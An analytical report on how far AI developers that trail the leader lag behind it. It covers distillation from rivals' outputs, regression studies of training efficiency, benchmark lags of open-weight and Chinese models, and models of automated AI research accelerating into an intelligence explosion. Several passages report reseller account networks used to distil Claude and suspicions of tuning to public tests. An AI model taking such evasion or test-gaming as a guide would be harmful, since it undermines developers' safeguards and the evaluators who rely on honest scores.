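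Comparing the wording of models' answers cannot easily settle whether one developer trained on another's outputs, because two models can share phrases if both learned from web pages that contain AI-written text. One analysis of characteristic phrases suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on outputs from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

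### How much of a tenfold gap distillation closes

Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over but does not close it. The estimate draws on three kinds of evidence:

- The distilled Qwen models needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary models with similar scores on GPQA, and more than a hundred times less on MATH.
- Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Since other improvements contributed, Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit for distillation.
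- OpenAI's "mini" models, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The estimate is weak mainly because each of these measures something different. Fewer tokens and fewer parameters both save compute, but Epoch AI doesn't know how the savings would combine or convert into a single figure. The size of OpenAI's mini models is inferred from how fast they run. OpenAI also has full access to its own teacher models, including their output probabilities, while an outside rival has to work from text and avoid losing its accounts. The contrast between MATH and GPQA also shows that one can find almost any saving by picking the right test.

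Even so, a several-fold saving would have a large effect on the lag. If distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by a constant factor, the running example, in which the leader has ten times the compute, gives these results:

| Gain from distillation | Lag with shared algorithms | Lag with private algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 20 months |
| Threefold | 6 months | 15 months |
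| Fivefold | 3 months | 12 months |
| Tenfold | None | 9 months |

The bottom row of the shared column cannot occur in practice, because a follower cannot imitate a model before it exists. The lag must be at least as long as the time between the leader finishing a model and the follower releasing a product that has learned from it. If the leader releases a model as soon as it is finished and the follower needs two months to gather outputs and retrain, the lag is at least two months, however much compute distillation saves.

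The table also applies only to the capability of finished models. If the follower lost access to the teacher, its next models would again depend on its own algorithms.

### How a leader can slow a fast follower

A fast follower lets its rival take the risks, then copies whatever works. Epoch AI thinks this could make it easier to leapfrog the leader later, since a developer that saves money on research can spend it on something original. But copying only takes the follower to the frontier. From there it has to discover methods itself, with less compute for experiments, and the leader can copy any method it publishes.

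The leader can also slow its followers somewhat by publishing less, which forces them to rediscover methods or hire people who know them. The leader may lose little by doing this if everyone else keeps publishing, but if its rivals also became more secretive, it would lose access to their ideas.

When a leader delays releasing a model, rivals must wait longer both for proof that something works and for outputs they can use to train their own models. If the leader in the last example kept each new model to itself for six months, distillation could not bring the lag below eight months. The leader would give up six months of sales from every model, and it might need that revenue to pay for its next data center. It could still use each model for its own research during those months.

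A leader can instead sell its best models only to selected customers, or hide the parts of the models' output most useful for training, but neither measure fully prevents imitation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it reports that resellers get around the ban with networks of accounts. One network, according to Anthropic, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that were closed. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It now shares warning signs with other companies, checks certain kinds of accounts more carefully, and is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers.

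Restricting access could still help a leader more than guarding its methods. In the running example with shared algorithms, a 2.5-month delay in the spread of methods adds only about a month to the lag. If followers were gaining a factor of five from distillation, ending it would eventually add about eight months.

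## What measured progress and observed lags show

If developers share their algorithms, those that train with the same compute at the same time should end up with equally capable models. If each developer depends on its own research, those with more research compute should get more capability from each unit of training compute, and their rivals should trail by longer. Followers trail by only a few months, which favors shared progress, but some developers get far more capability than others from the same compute, which favors self-generated progress.

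### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute, release date and test score of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad set of hard multiple-choice questions. They then estimated

ln[score ÷ (1 − score)] = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

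The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, adjusted for guessing. The period effect is the same for every model from the same period, so it measures shared progress. The developer effect is the same for all of one developer's models and measures that developer's "secret sauce". The remainder captures what is specific to a single model.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so an effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e ÷ 0.79). By this conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, close to the tripling in the running example.

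The 7.5-fold figure is less reliable than it looks. Nearly all of the gain came between the first and second periods, and none came between the second and third. The same conversion gives only 2.2-fold for the ten major developers, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero shared progress. It gives 1.7-fold for the smaller half of those developers' models and 51-fold for the larger half.

The differences between developers are also large:

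| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Range within one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 50–76 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 47–78 |
| xAI | 13 | 1.5–120 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1.4–79 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.3–60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 4–13 |
| Google | 6 | 3.5–11 |
| Meta | 5 | 2–11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2–4.4 |

(The ranges ignore uncertainty about the effect of compute.)

The 61-fold advantage is relative to a group of small developers, not another leading company. The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to show whether those companies were more efficient than Alibaba. Efficiency also varies a lot within a single company. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, after allowing for who made them and when.

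### How much of the frontier comes from compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. In log-odds, compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The remainder lowered the total by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and developer would suggest.

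That negative remainder may mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient, or that it used less compute than the study assumed. OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, so the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. This is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, which xAI released later. If the true number were a tenth of that estimate, compute would have added 2.1 instead of 2.9. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the largest source of growth at the frontier.

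Compute's share of the gains also depends on the choice of coefficients. In the regression for the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47. With the coefficients from that regression, compute would have added 1.7, shared progress 0.8 and the difference between developers 0.7. Compute's share would fall from about three quarters to just over half.

Efficiency matters more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Developer effects contributed 0.8 to this improvement and shared progress 0.7, so roughly half of it was private.

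### What the regression cannot separate

A developer effect shows that some efficiency is private, but not that research compute produced it. The cause could equally be talented staff, a purchased dataset or access to a strong teacher model, all of which Mertens and colleagues include in the effect. A fixed effect is also constant over time by construction, so it can't show whether the leaders' advantage was growing.

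The period effect has the opposite problem. If ten companies each discovered the same trick in secret during the same year, the regression would record shared progress, even though nothing had spread between them.

A developer that trains larger models usually also runs more experiments. If those experiments lead to private algorithmic improvements, the regression attributes part of the gain to the size of the training run. The large role of compute at the frontier is therefore compatible with either shared or self-generated algorithmic progress.

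A better test would compare each developer's efficiency with its research compute. The closest comparison in the study uses the average size of each developer's models. Developers whose models were ten times larger had an efficiency factor 6.6 points lower, on the scale of the table above. This effect is large and the opposite of what private progress should produce, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant. It may also reflect the fact that small models are easier to improve.

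### Convergence on a public leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* tracks the ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. The ratings come from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The study uses eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

Among the 12 developers with enough releases, trailing the best rival in a category by 10 more rating points was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 and strongest among weaker models. Regression to the mean could explain some of this, since a model that scores badly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores better, but the study's checks suggest that noise doesn't explain all of it.

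This pattern does not prove copying, because a stronger rival made no clear difference and developers may have had easier improvements left to make. The statistical model also gives each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category, so a developer could close half of any unusually large gap with every release and still stay behind permanently.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. New entrants bring tenth place closer to first even if no existing developer catches up. Voters may also find it harder to tell models apart once most answers are good. The study does not establish what caused the convergence.

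### How far behind followers are

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. That is the time since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score of 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

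Those figures count back from December 3, so they grow daily until a better open model appears. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, so Moonshot's own lag was 52 days. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi beat Fable 5.1 and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5.

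Lags are longer in some subjects. Barry used an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* is a broader comparison that covers 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
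|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, general index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
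| Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models, general index, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

Estimates of China's lag vary even more, ranging from four to 14 months in the table. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate from September 2026. The online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* concerns a US government evaluation from May. One participant suggested that the Chinese model may have been tuned for public tests, but also raised the less charitable possibility that US models do best on tests only the US government can run.

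Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report put the American lead at 2.7% in March. This is a difference in scores, and a small difference can represent months of work. For example, the four-month lag reported by Epoch AI corresponds to a gap of 8 points on an index where GPT-5 scores 150, or about 5%.

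The 8-point gap also suggests that the four-month figure may be too low. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The estimates may differ because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to match an open one often scores well above it, so its developer had probably reached the open model's level some time before the release.

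The lag also shows no clear trend. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models and predicted that it would disappear on December 3, 2026, the day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has too. If the compute gap is constant, the lag should be constant whether algorithmic progress is shared or self-generated, so a steady lag does not favor either assumption.

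### Followers' compute

To compare these lags with the models' predictions, one needs the compute ratio k, which few developers disclose. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several leading models from 2025:

| Model | Release | Training compute (calculations) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
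| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

(Epoch AI calls the first three compute estimates speculative and the last one likely.)

Measured against GPT-5, k was about 4.4 for Alibaba and 16 for Moonshot. Both Chinese models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, and above every earlier model in Epoch AI's data. Their lags were therefore about five and seven months. If compute quadruples and efficiency triples every year, as in the running example, the two assumptions predict much more:

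| Developer | Compute ratio (k) | Predicted lag, shared progress | Predicted lag, private progress | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 4.4 | 7 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| Moonshot | 16 | 13 months | 24 months | 7 months |

The margins of error on the scores are wide enough to move these lags by months. Still, the result agrees with the broader evidence. A k of 10 predicts a lag of 11 months with shared progress and 20 months with private progress, while most measured lags are between three and ten months. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert was also surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given their advantage in compute.

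### Why the lags are shorter than predicted

The true compute ratio may be smaller than 10, or distillation may make up part of the difference. The next table shows how large each effect would have to be to explain a given lag by itself.

| Observed lag | k needed, shared progress | k needed, private progress | Distillation gain needed if k = 10, shared progress | Distillation gain needed if k = 10, private progress |
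|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.4-fold | 33-fold |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.4-fold | 27-fold |
| 7 months | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.3-fold | 15-fold |
| 9 months | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.6-fold | 9.6-fold |

A smaller compute ratio can explain some of the discrepancy for Alibaba, but not for Moonshot or the still smaller Chinese developers. If progress is private, a follower would need almost half of the leader's compute to be only seven months behind. Lags also depend on more than compute. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's.

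Distillation distinguishes the two assumptions better. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation gives a several-fold saving. That is enough to explain every lag in the table if progress is shared, but none of them if progress is private, because the follower would then have to make up for worse algorithms as well as less compute. Algorithms don't have to spread instantly for distillation to explain a lag. If diffusion closes 10.6% of the efficiency gap each month, as in Gan's model, a 4.5-fold gain from distillation would explain a lag of seven months.

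One case from cybersecurity suggests that distillation does not fully explain how trailing developers catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted cyber defenders, so outsiders had little chance to collect its outputs. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack tools without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai could still have learned from other closed models, and the two models may not be equally good at building these tools.

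Followers may also look closer than they are because they prepare for well-known tests. The lag in *How far behind are open models?* is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot published its weights. But it scored 32.2% on the hacking tests that British and American government institutes ran for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the best US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The private tests may cover skills that followers have neglected, so preparation for public tests may not explain the full four months.

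Release delays also hide part of the lead. If the leader holds back a finished model for six months and the follower waits two, the public lag is four months shorter than the real one. A follower that appears nine months behind on private tests would really be 11 months behind if leaders held models back two months longer than followers did. That matches the prediction for shared progress and a k of 10, with no distillation. The real lag would reach the 20 months predicted for private progress only if leaders held every model back 11 months longer than followers, and 11 months is about how long OpenAI kept o1 secret.

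### How fast followers can catch up

Followers may also be catching up faster than the running example assumes. Its threefold yearly gain is close to estimates of how quickly algorithms improve overall, but a follower only needs a more efficient way to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. This "catch-up efficiency" can improve faster because the follower can use the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is possible.

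An analysis posted in December 2025 estimated catch-up efficiency from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fitted a trend to the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold.

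If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of F every year and the follower's own compute quadruples, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up after

ln 10 ÷ (ln F + ln 4) years.

This gives 6.6 months for a 16-fold reduction and 5.0 months for a 60-fold one. Both are well within the range of observed lags.

The estimate and the lags partly measure the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. When DeepSeek or Alibaba matches an American model's score with much less compute, the result both shortens the measured lag and steepens the efficiency trend. The estimate already includes any gains from distillation and from tuning for tests, so adding those gains separately would count them twice. Nor does the estimate show whether progress came from shared methods, a follower's own research or a rival's outputs.

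The estimate is also very uncertain. At individual scores, the yearly reduction ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The analyst's overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold, which corresponds to lags from 13 months down to four months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about tenfold, but described the method as unreliable.

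Critics focused on inefficient reference models. If the first model to reach a score used an enormous amount of compute, the next one will seem to show a breakthrough. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score with roughly a tenth of that, but algorithms had not become ten times better in a week. One critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

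The analyst removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned for the tests and because reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to use. Their forecasts were still close. For a score that DeepSeek had reached in September 2025, the critic expected the required compute to fall about 13-fold in a year, and the analyst expected 20-fold.

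### More compute but lower scores

The inefficient models that complicate these trends are also evidence against fully shared progress. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5. If xAI's algorithms had been as good as OpenAI's, Grok 4 should have been about ten months ahead. But GPT-5 scored higher when it came out a month later.

The private model predicts this for a recent entrant that acquires a lot of compute quickly, such as xAI, which was founded in 2023. A slow spread of methods from older companies would have a similar effect. The evidence is limited, since both compute figures are speculative and xAI may have used its compute badly. Mertens and colleagues did not find xAI less efficient than OpenAI, although their estimates for both companies are very imprecise.

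## Automated research run on each developer's own compute

Most of the leads measured so far date from a time when people did the research. Better algorithms gave a developer better models, but those models did little to help find the next algorithms. If AI systems take over the research, better algorithms also give a developer better researchers, which can help it widen its algorithmic lead.

### From better algorithms to more research

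Under the research law, a developer's efficiency grows at the rate θ × S^p × A^(−b), where S is its research input. Until now, S has been the research compute that the developer buys. Automation changes it in three steps:

1. The developer runs AI systems as researchers, and the more inference compute it has, the more of them it can run.
2. Better algorithms get more research out of the same chips, because each system needs less compute or does better work.
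3. Research input therefore becomes compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's own models, or S = A × C. (C here is the compute used for research, not for training.)

Putting this into the law gives

efficiency growth = θ × C^p × A^(p−b).

Efficiency gains now speed up further progress by adding to the research input (the p in the exponent) and slow it by using up the easier ideas (the b).

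Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, nothing leaks, and research returns r (which equal p/b) are 0.5. With human researchers, the leader's algorithms end up 3.2 times as efficient as the follower's. Once models do the research, that advantage multiplies the compute advantage, so the leader has 32 times the research input instead of ten. An input ratio of 32 gives an efficiency ratio of 5.6, which raises the input ratio to 56. That gives an efficiency ratio of 7.5, and the ratio keeps rising in smaller steps as it converges to 10.

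In general, the long-run efficiency ratio R has to satisfy R = (k × R)^r, which gives

R = k^(r/(1−r)).

| Research returns (r) | Yearly efficiency growth, human research | Yearly efficiency growth, automated research | Efficiency ratio, human research | Efficiency ratio, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2.6-fold | 25-fold | 5.0 | 215 |
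| 0.8 | 3-fold | 256-fold | 6.3 | 10,000 |

(The leader has ten times the compute, and compute quadruples every year for both developers.)

The last row is close to the running example, where r is 0.79. Small differences in r have little effect while people do the research but a very large one once it is automated.

The lead in time doesn't change in any row. A follower that automates its research at the same stage as the leader did remains 20 months behind, both before and after automation. The efficiency ratio grows only because the leader now makes more progress in 20 months.

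S = A × C simplifies by assuming that a 1% gain in efficiency always yields 1% more research from the same chips. If it yielded only 0.5% more, the feedback would be half as strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lets that figure vary and separately models how better AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The formula also understates the leading developer's lead because it ignores that developer's larger training runs, which make its models better researchers than its algorithms alone would. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then improve the algorithms.

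### Returns above one

If r is above 1, the steps get larger. With r at 1.2 and a tenfold lead in compute, the efficiency ratio goes from 16 to about 440 and then to 23,000, and it never levels off. Each developer's own efficiency growth also speeds up. If p is 0.6 and b is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the one before, even if the developer adds no chips.

The follower's 20-month delay may now be long enough for the leader to finish its acceleration before the follower's begins. If software has a limit and both developers eventually reach it, their algorithms will be equally good and they will differ only in compute. The divergence is then temporary, though in the meantime the leader might use its advantage to buy enough compute, or block enough of the follower's access to it, to make the divergence permanent.

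### When progress outruns diffusion

Some of the leader's methods will reach the follower, so diffusion still removes δ × x a year from the efficiency gap x. But the feedback ψ, which was −b × g with human research, becomes

ψ = (p − b) × g.

Each unit of gap still lowers the leader's growth by b × g, but now also raises it by p × g through better researchers. Sytsma's RAND model represents self-reinforcing technology with a constant, whereas this feedback gets stronger as progress speeds up.

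When r is below 1, the feedback remains negative, so the gap stays bounded, and diffusion keeps it small. If r is 0.5 (p = 0.5, b = 1) and δ is 1.2 a year, or 10% a month, which is close to the rate in Gan's main scenario, automation raises the leader's efficiency advantage from 1.4 to 1.9, compared with a rise from 3.2 to 10 when nothing leaks. The lag falls from 15 months to 13 because discoveries come faster and the follower receives some of them.

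When r is above 1, the feedback is positive and a fixed diffusion rate can be too slow. Two developers with equal compute will drift apart after a small head start if (p − b) × g is greater than δ, which means

g > δ ÷ (p − b).

With p at 0.6, b at 0.5 and δ at 1.2, the threshold for g is 12, at which efficiency would double every three weeks. If efficiency now triples every year, g is about 1.1, so progress would have to be about eleven times as fast as it is today to reach the threshold.

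A developer with more compute doesn't have to wait for the threshold. The next table gives the gap at which research and diffusion balance when the leader has ten times the compute and progress stays at a given pace.

| Growth rate of the leader's efficiency (g) | Leader's efficiency advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (tripling every year) | 2.0 | 14.5 months |
| 3.3 | 9 | 11.5 months |
| 6 | 65 | 10.5 months |
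| 12 | 8,000 | 10 months |

(p is 0.6, b is 0.5, δ is 1.2, and compute quadruples every year. If g is rising quickly, the gap will be smaller than these figures because it takes time to open.)

The efficiency advantage grows about 4,000-fold from the top row to the bottom while the lag falls by a third.

How soon g could reach 12 depends mostly on how much full automation immediately speeds up software progress. With no immediate boost, growing compute and the feedback together would take g from 1.1 to 12 in about two years. With a fixed stock of chips, it would take about eight years and more than a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency, which may not be possible. But replacing people with a much larger number of AI researchers should also cause a jump. Forethought's median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. An eightfold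 jump would raise g from 1.1 to 8.8, and it would then reach 12 in about two months with growing compute or four with a fixed stock. Forethought also thinks that software has recently been doubling in efficiency every three months, much faster than tripling every year. If so, the jump alone would take g to about 22.

### Who can run the leader's best model

The results above assume that each developer does research with its own models. But a follower may be able to rent the leader's best model, or download it if the leader publishes the weights. The follower's research input is then the leader's efficiency times the follower's own compute. The leader's better algorithms help both developers equally, so the p × g term cancels and the feedback returns to −b × g. Without any leaks, the ratio falls from k^(r/(1−r)) to k^r, which is bounded even when r is above 1. For a tenfold compute lead and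 an r of 1.2, it settles at about 16.

Access makes little difference at today's pace. With the values in the last table, it would lower the leader's efficiency advantage from 2.0 to 1.8, but at a g of 12 the reduction would be from 8,000 to less than 10. With access, a developer's head start over a rival with equal compute would halve every six weeks even if no methods leaked, whereas without access it would keep growing.

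Access also has to be prompt. If efficiency triples every year, a three-month-old model is only about 1.3 times less efficient than the newest one, so a follower that downloads the best open-weight model gives up little. At a g of 12, a three-month-old model would be 20 times less efficient, and the leader's advantage would settle at around 150 instead of less than 10. A leader could therefore sell its models to everyone and still extend its lead if it kept each one for internal use for the first few months.

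A follower with perfect access still has fewer chips, so it runs fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments and still faces a ratio of k^r. Renting is a partial exception, because a customer that rents a model also rents the chips that run it, at a price that includes the leader's profit. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices. A follower with 100 researchers who each used that much would pay about $60 million a year, more than half of what MiniMax spent on research and development compute outside its final training runs.

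A policy can therefore change who has access to models without changing who owns compute, and vice versa. Restricting chips raises k but leaves the feedback negative as long as the follower can use the leader's models. Withholding the models turns the feedback positive if r is above 1, even between developers with the same number of chips.

### Estimates of research returns

Automation can produce a runaway lead only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how quickly software improves with how quickly research effort grows, measured by the number of human researchers. One of their data points is that the compute needed to run image recognition at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably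 above 1.

But part of that improvement came from growing experiments, and automated researchers would not necessarily get more chips to run experiments on. Whether progress runs away depends on r for research labor alone, meaning the return to that labor with compute for experiments held fixed. Forethought discounts the earlier estimates for this reason and also adjusts them for AI researchers becoming smarter over time. Its resulting estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

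*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not stop an acceleration, but calls the data limited and the models stylized.

| Estimate | What counts as research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, AI software as a whole | Number of researchers | 1 to 4 |
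| Forethought | Research labor, with experiment compute fixed | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields | Research effort, from historical data | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research effort, assumed to triple yearly | About 1 |

Within this range, the threshold for outrunning diffusion is very sensitive to r. With p at 0.6 and δ at 1.2, the threshold value of g is 22 if r is 1.1, 6 if r is 1.5, and 4 if r is 2. If r is 1 or less, there is no threshold, because the feedback never becomes positive.

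Epoch AI describes the published estimates of r as falling on both sides of 1 and thinks that two errors bias them in opposite directions. Many of the estimates assume that software efficiency triples every year, but the Epoch AI author's best guess is now that it grows tenfold. Epoch AI says that correcting this should raise r several-fold. Under the research law, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input, so this correction would raise r by a factor of only about 2.1, which is still enough to lift most estimates well above 1.

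The other error in these estimates is crediting research with efficiency gains that may come from larger training runs. In the running example, if scale-dependent methods with an exponent of 0.39 (the figure for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers) supply part of the efficiency growth, research accounts for only about half of that growth, and r falls from 0.79 to 0.40. Under automated research, this would reduce the leader's advantage in discoveries from a factor of several thousand to less than ten.

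Epoch AI concluded that a software-driven explosion is less likely than it had thought, though still possible. It adds that the argument from scale may not apply to better data. If automated researchers can keep making better training tasks, they may be able to improve software rapidly without larger training runs. The author gives about a 15% chance to extreme outcomes such as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency in one year.

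### Whether compute holds automated research back

A developer that automates research suddenly has a lot more labor but the same number of chips for experiments. How much faster it progresses depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Forethought considers a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so that its research labor grows 900-fold. If labor and experiments have equal weight in research and the amount of experiment compute stays fixed, the results are very different depending on the elasticity:

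| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research input | Increase in the pace of progress (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 (substitutes) | 240-fold | 27-fold |

Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 and calls this an important assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its two models produced opposite results, so the data do not rule out either the top row or the bottom one. Data from four companies over a decade in which labor and compute grew together provide little evidence about what would happen if either input grew 900-fold by itself.

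Researchers' expectations suggest that labor can substitute fairly easily for compute. Those interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In another survey that Forethought cites, five researchers expected a 900-fold increase in labor to speed up overall AI progress between 2-fold and 20-fold, averaging 5-fold. But neither group had worked with 900 times as much labor per chip.

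The size of a lead depends on whether the leader's better algorithms also relieve the shortage. If labor is abundant and experiments limit progress, research input is the compute available for experiments, and the quality of the leader's AI researchers no longer matters. The feedback returns to −b × g and the efficiency ratio to k^r. A severe experiment bottleneck therefore has the same effect on the lead as giving the follower the leader's best model.

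Eth and Davidson describe a way around the bottleneck. Algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past, so a more efficient developer could run more of them on the same chips. If the number of useful experiments rose in proportion to A, the feedback would be fully restored. It would not be fully restored if every experiment had to be as large as the frontier models it was meant to improve, since developers would then use the saved compute for larger experiments.

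In an intermediate case, algorithms improve AI labor but not experiments. If r is 1 when labor and experiments grow together, and each has half the weight, the leader's efficiency ratio for a tenfold compute lead settles at 100. The ratio would be 10 with human research, and it would grow without limit if algorithms also made experiments cheaper.

Eth and Davidson also consider training time as a constraint. Each new generation of AI researchers has to be trained, which can take months. At a g of 12, algorithms would improve 20-fold during a three-month training run, so the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. A developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but would then have less left to improve the models. Cunningham and colleagues add scarce human labor as a possible bottleneck. If AI systems can do only some of the work, people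 have to do the rest, and extra inference compute becomes less and less valuable.

### How much research AI systems do now

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on automated research in the autumn of 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

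Agents are much better at some parts of research than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

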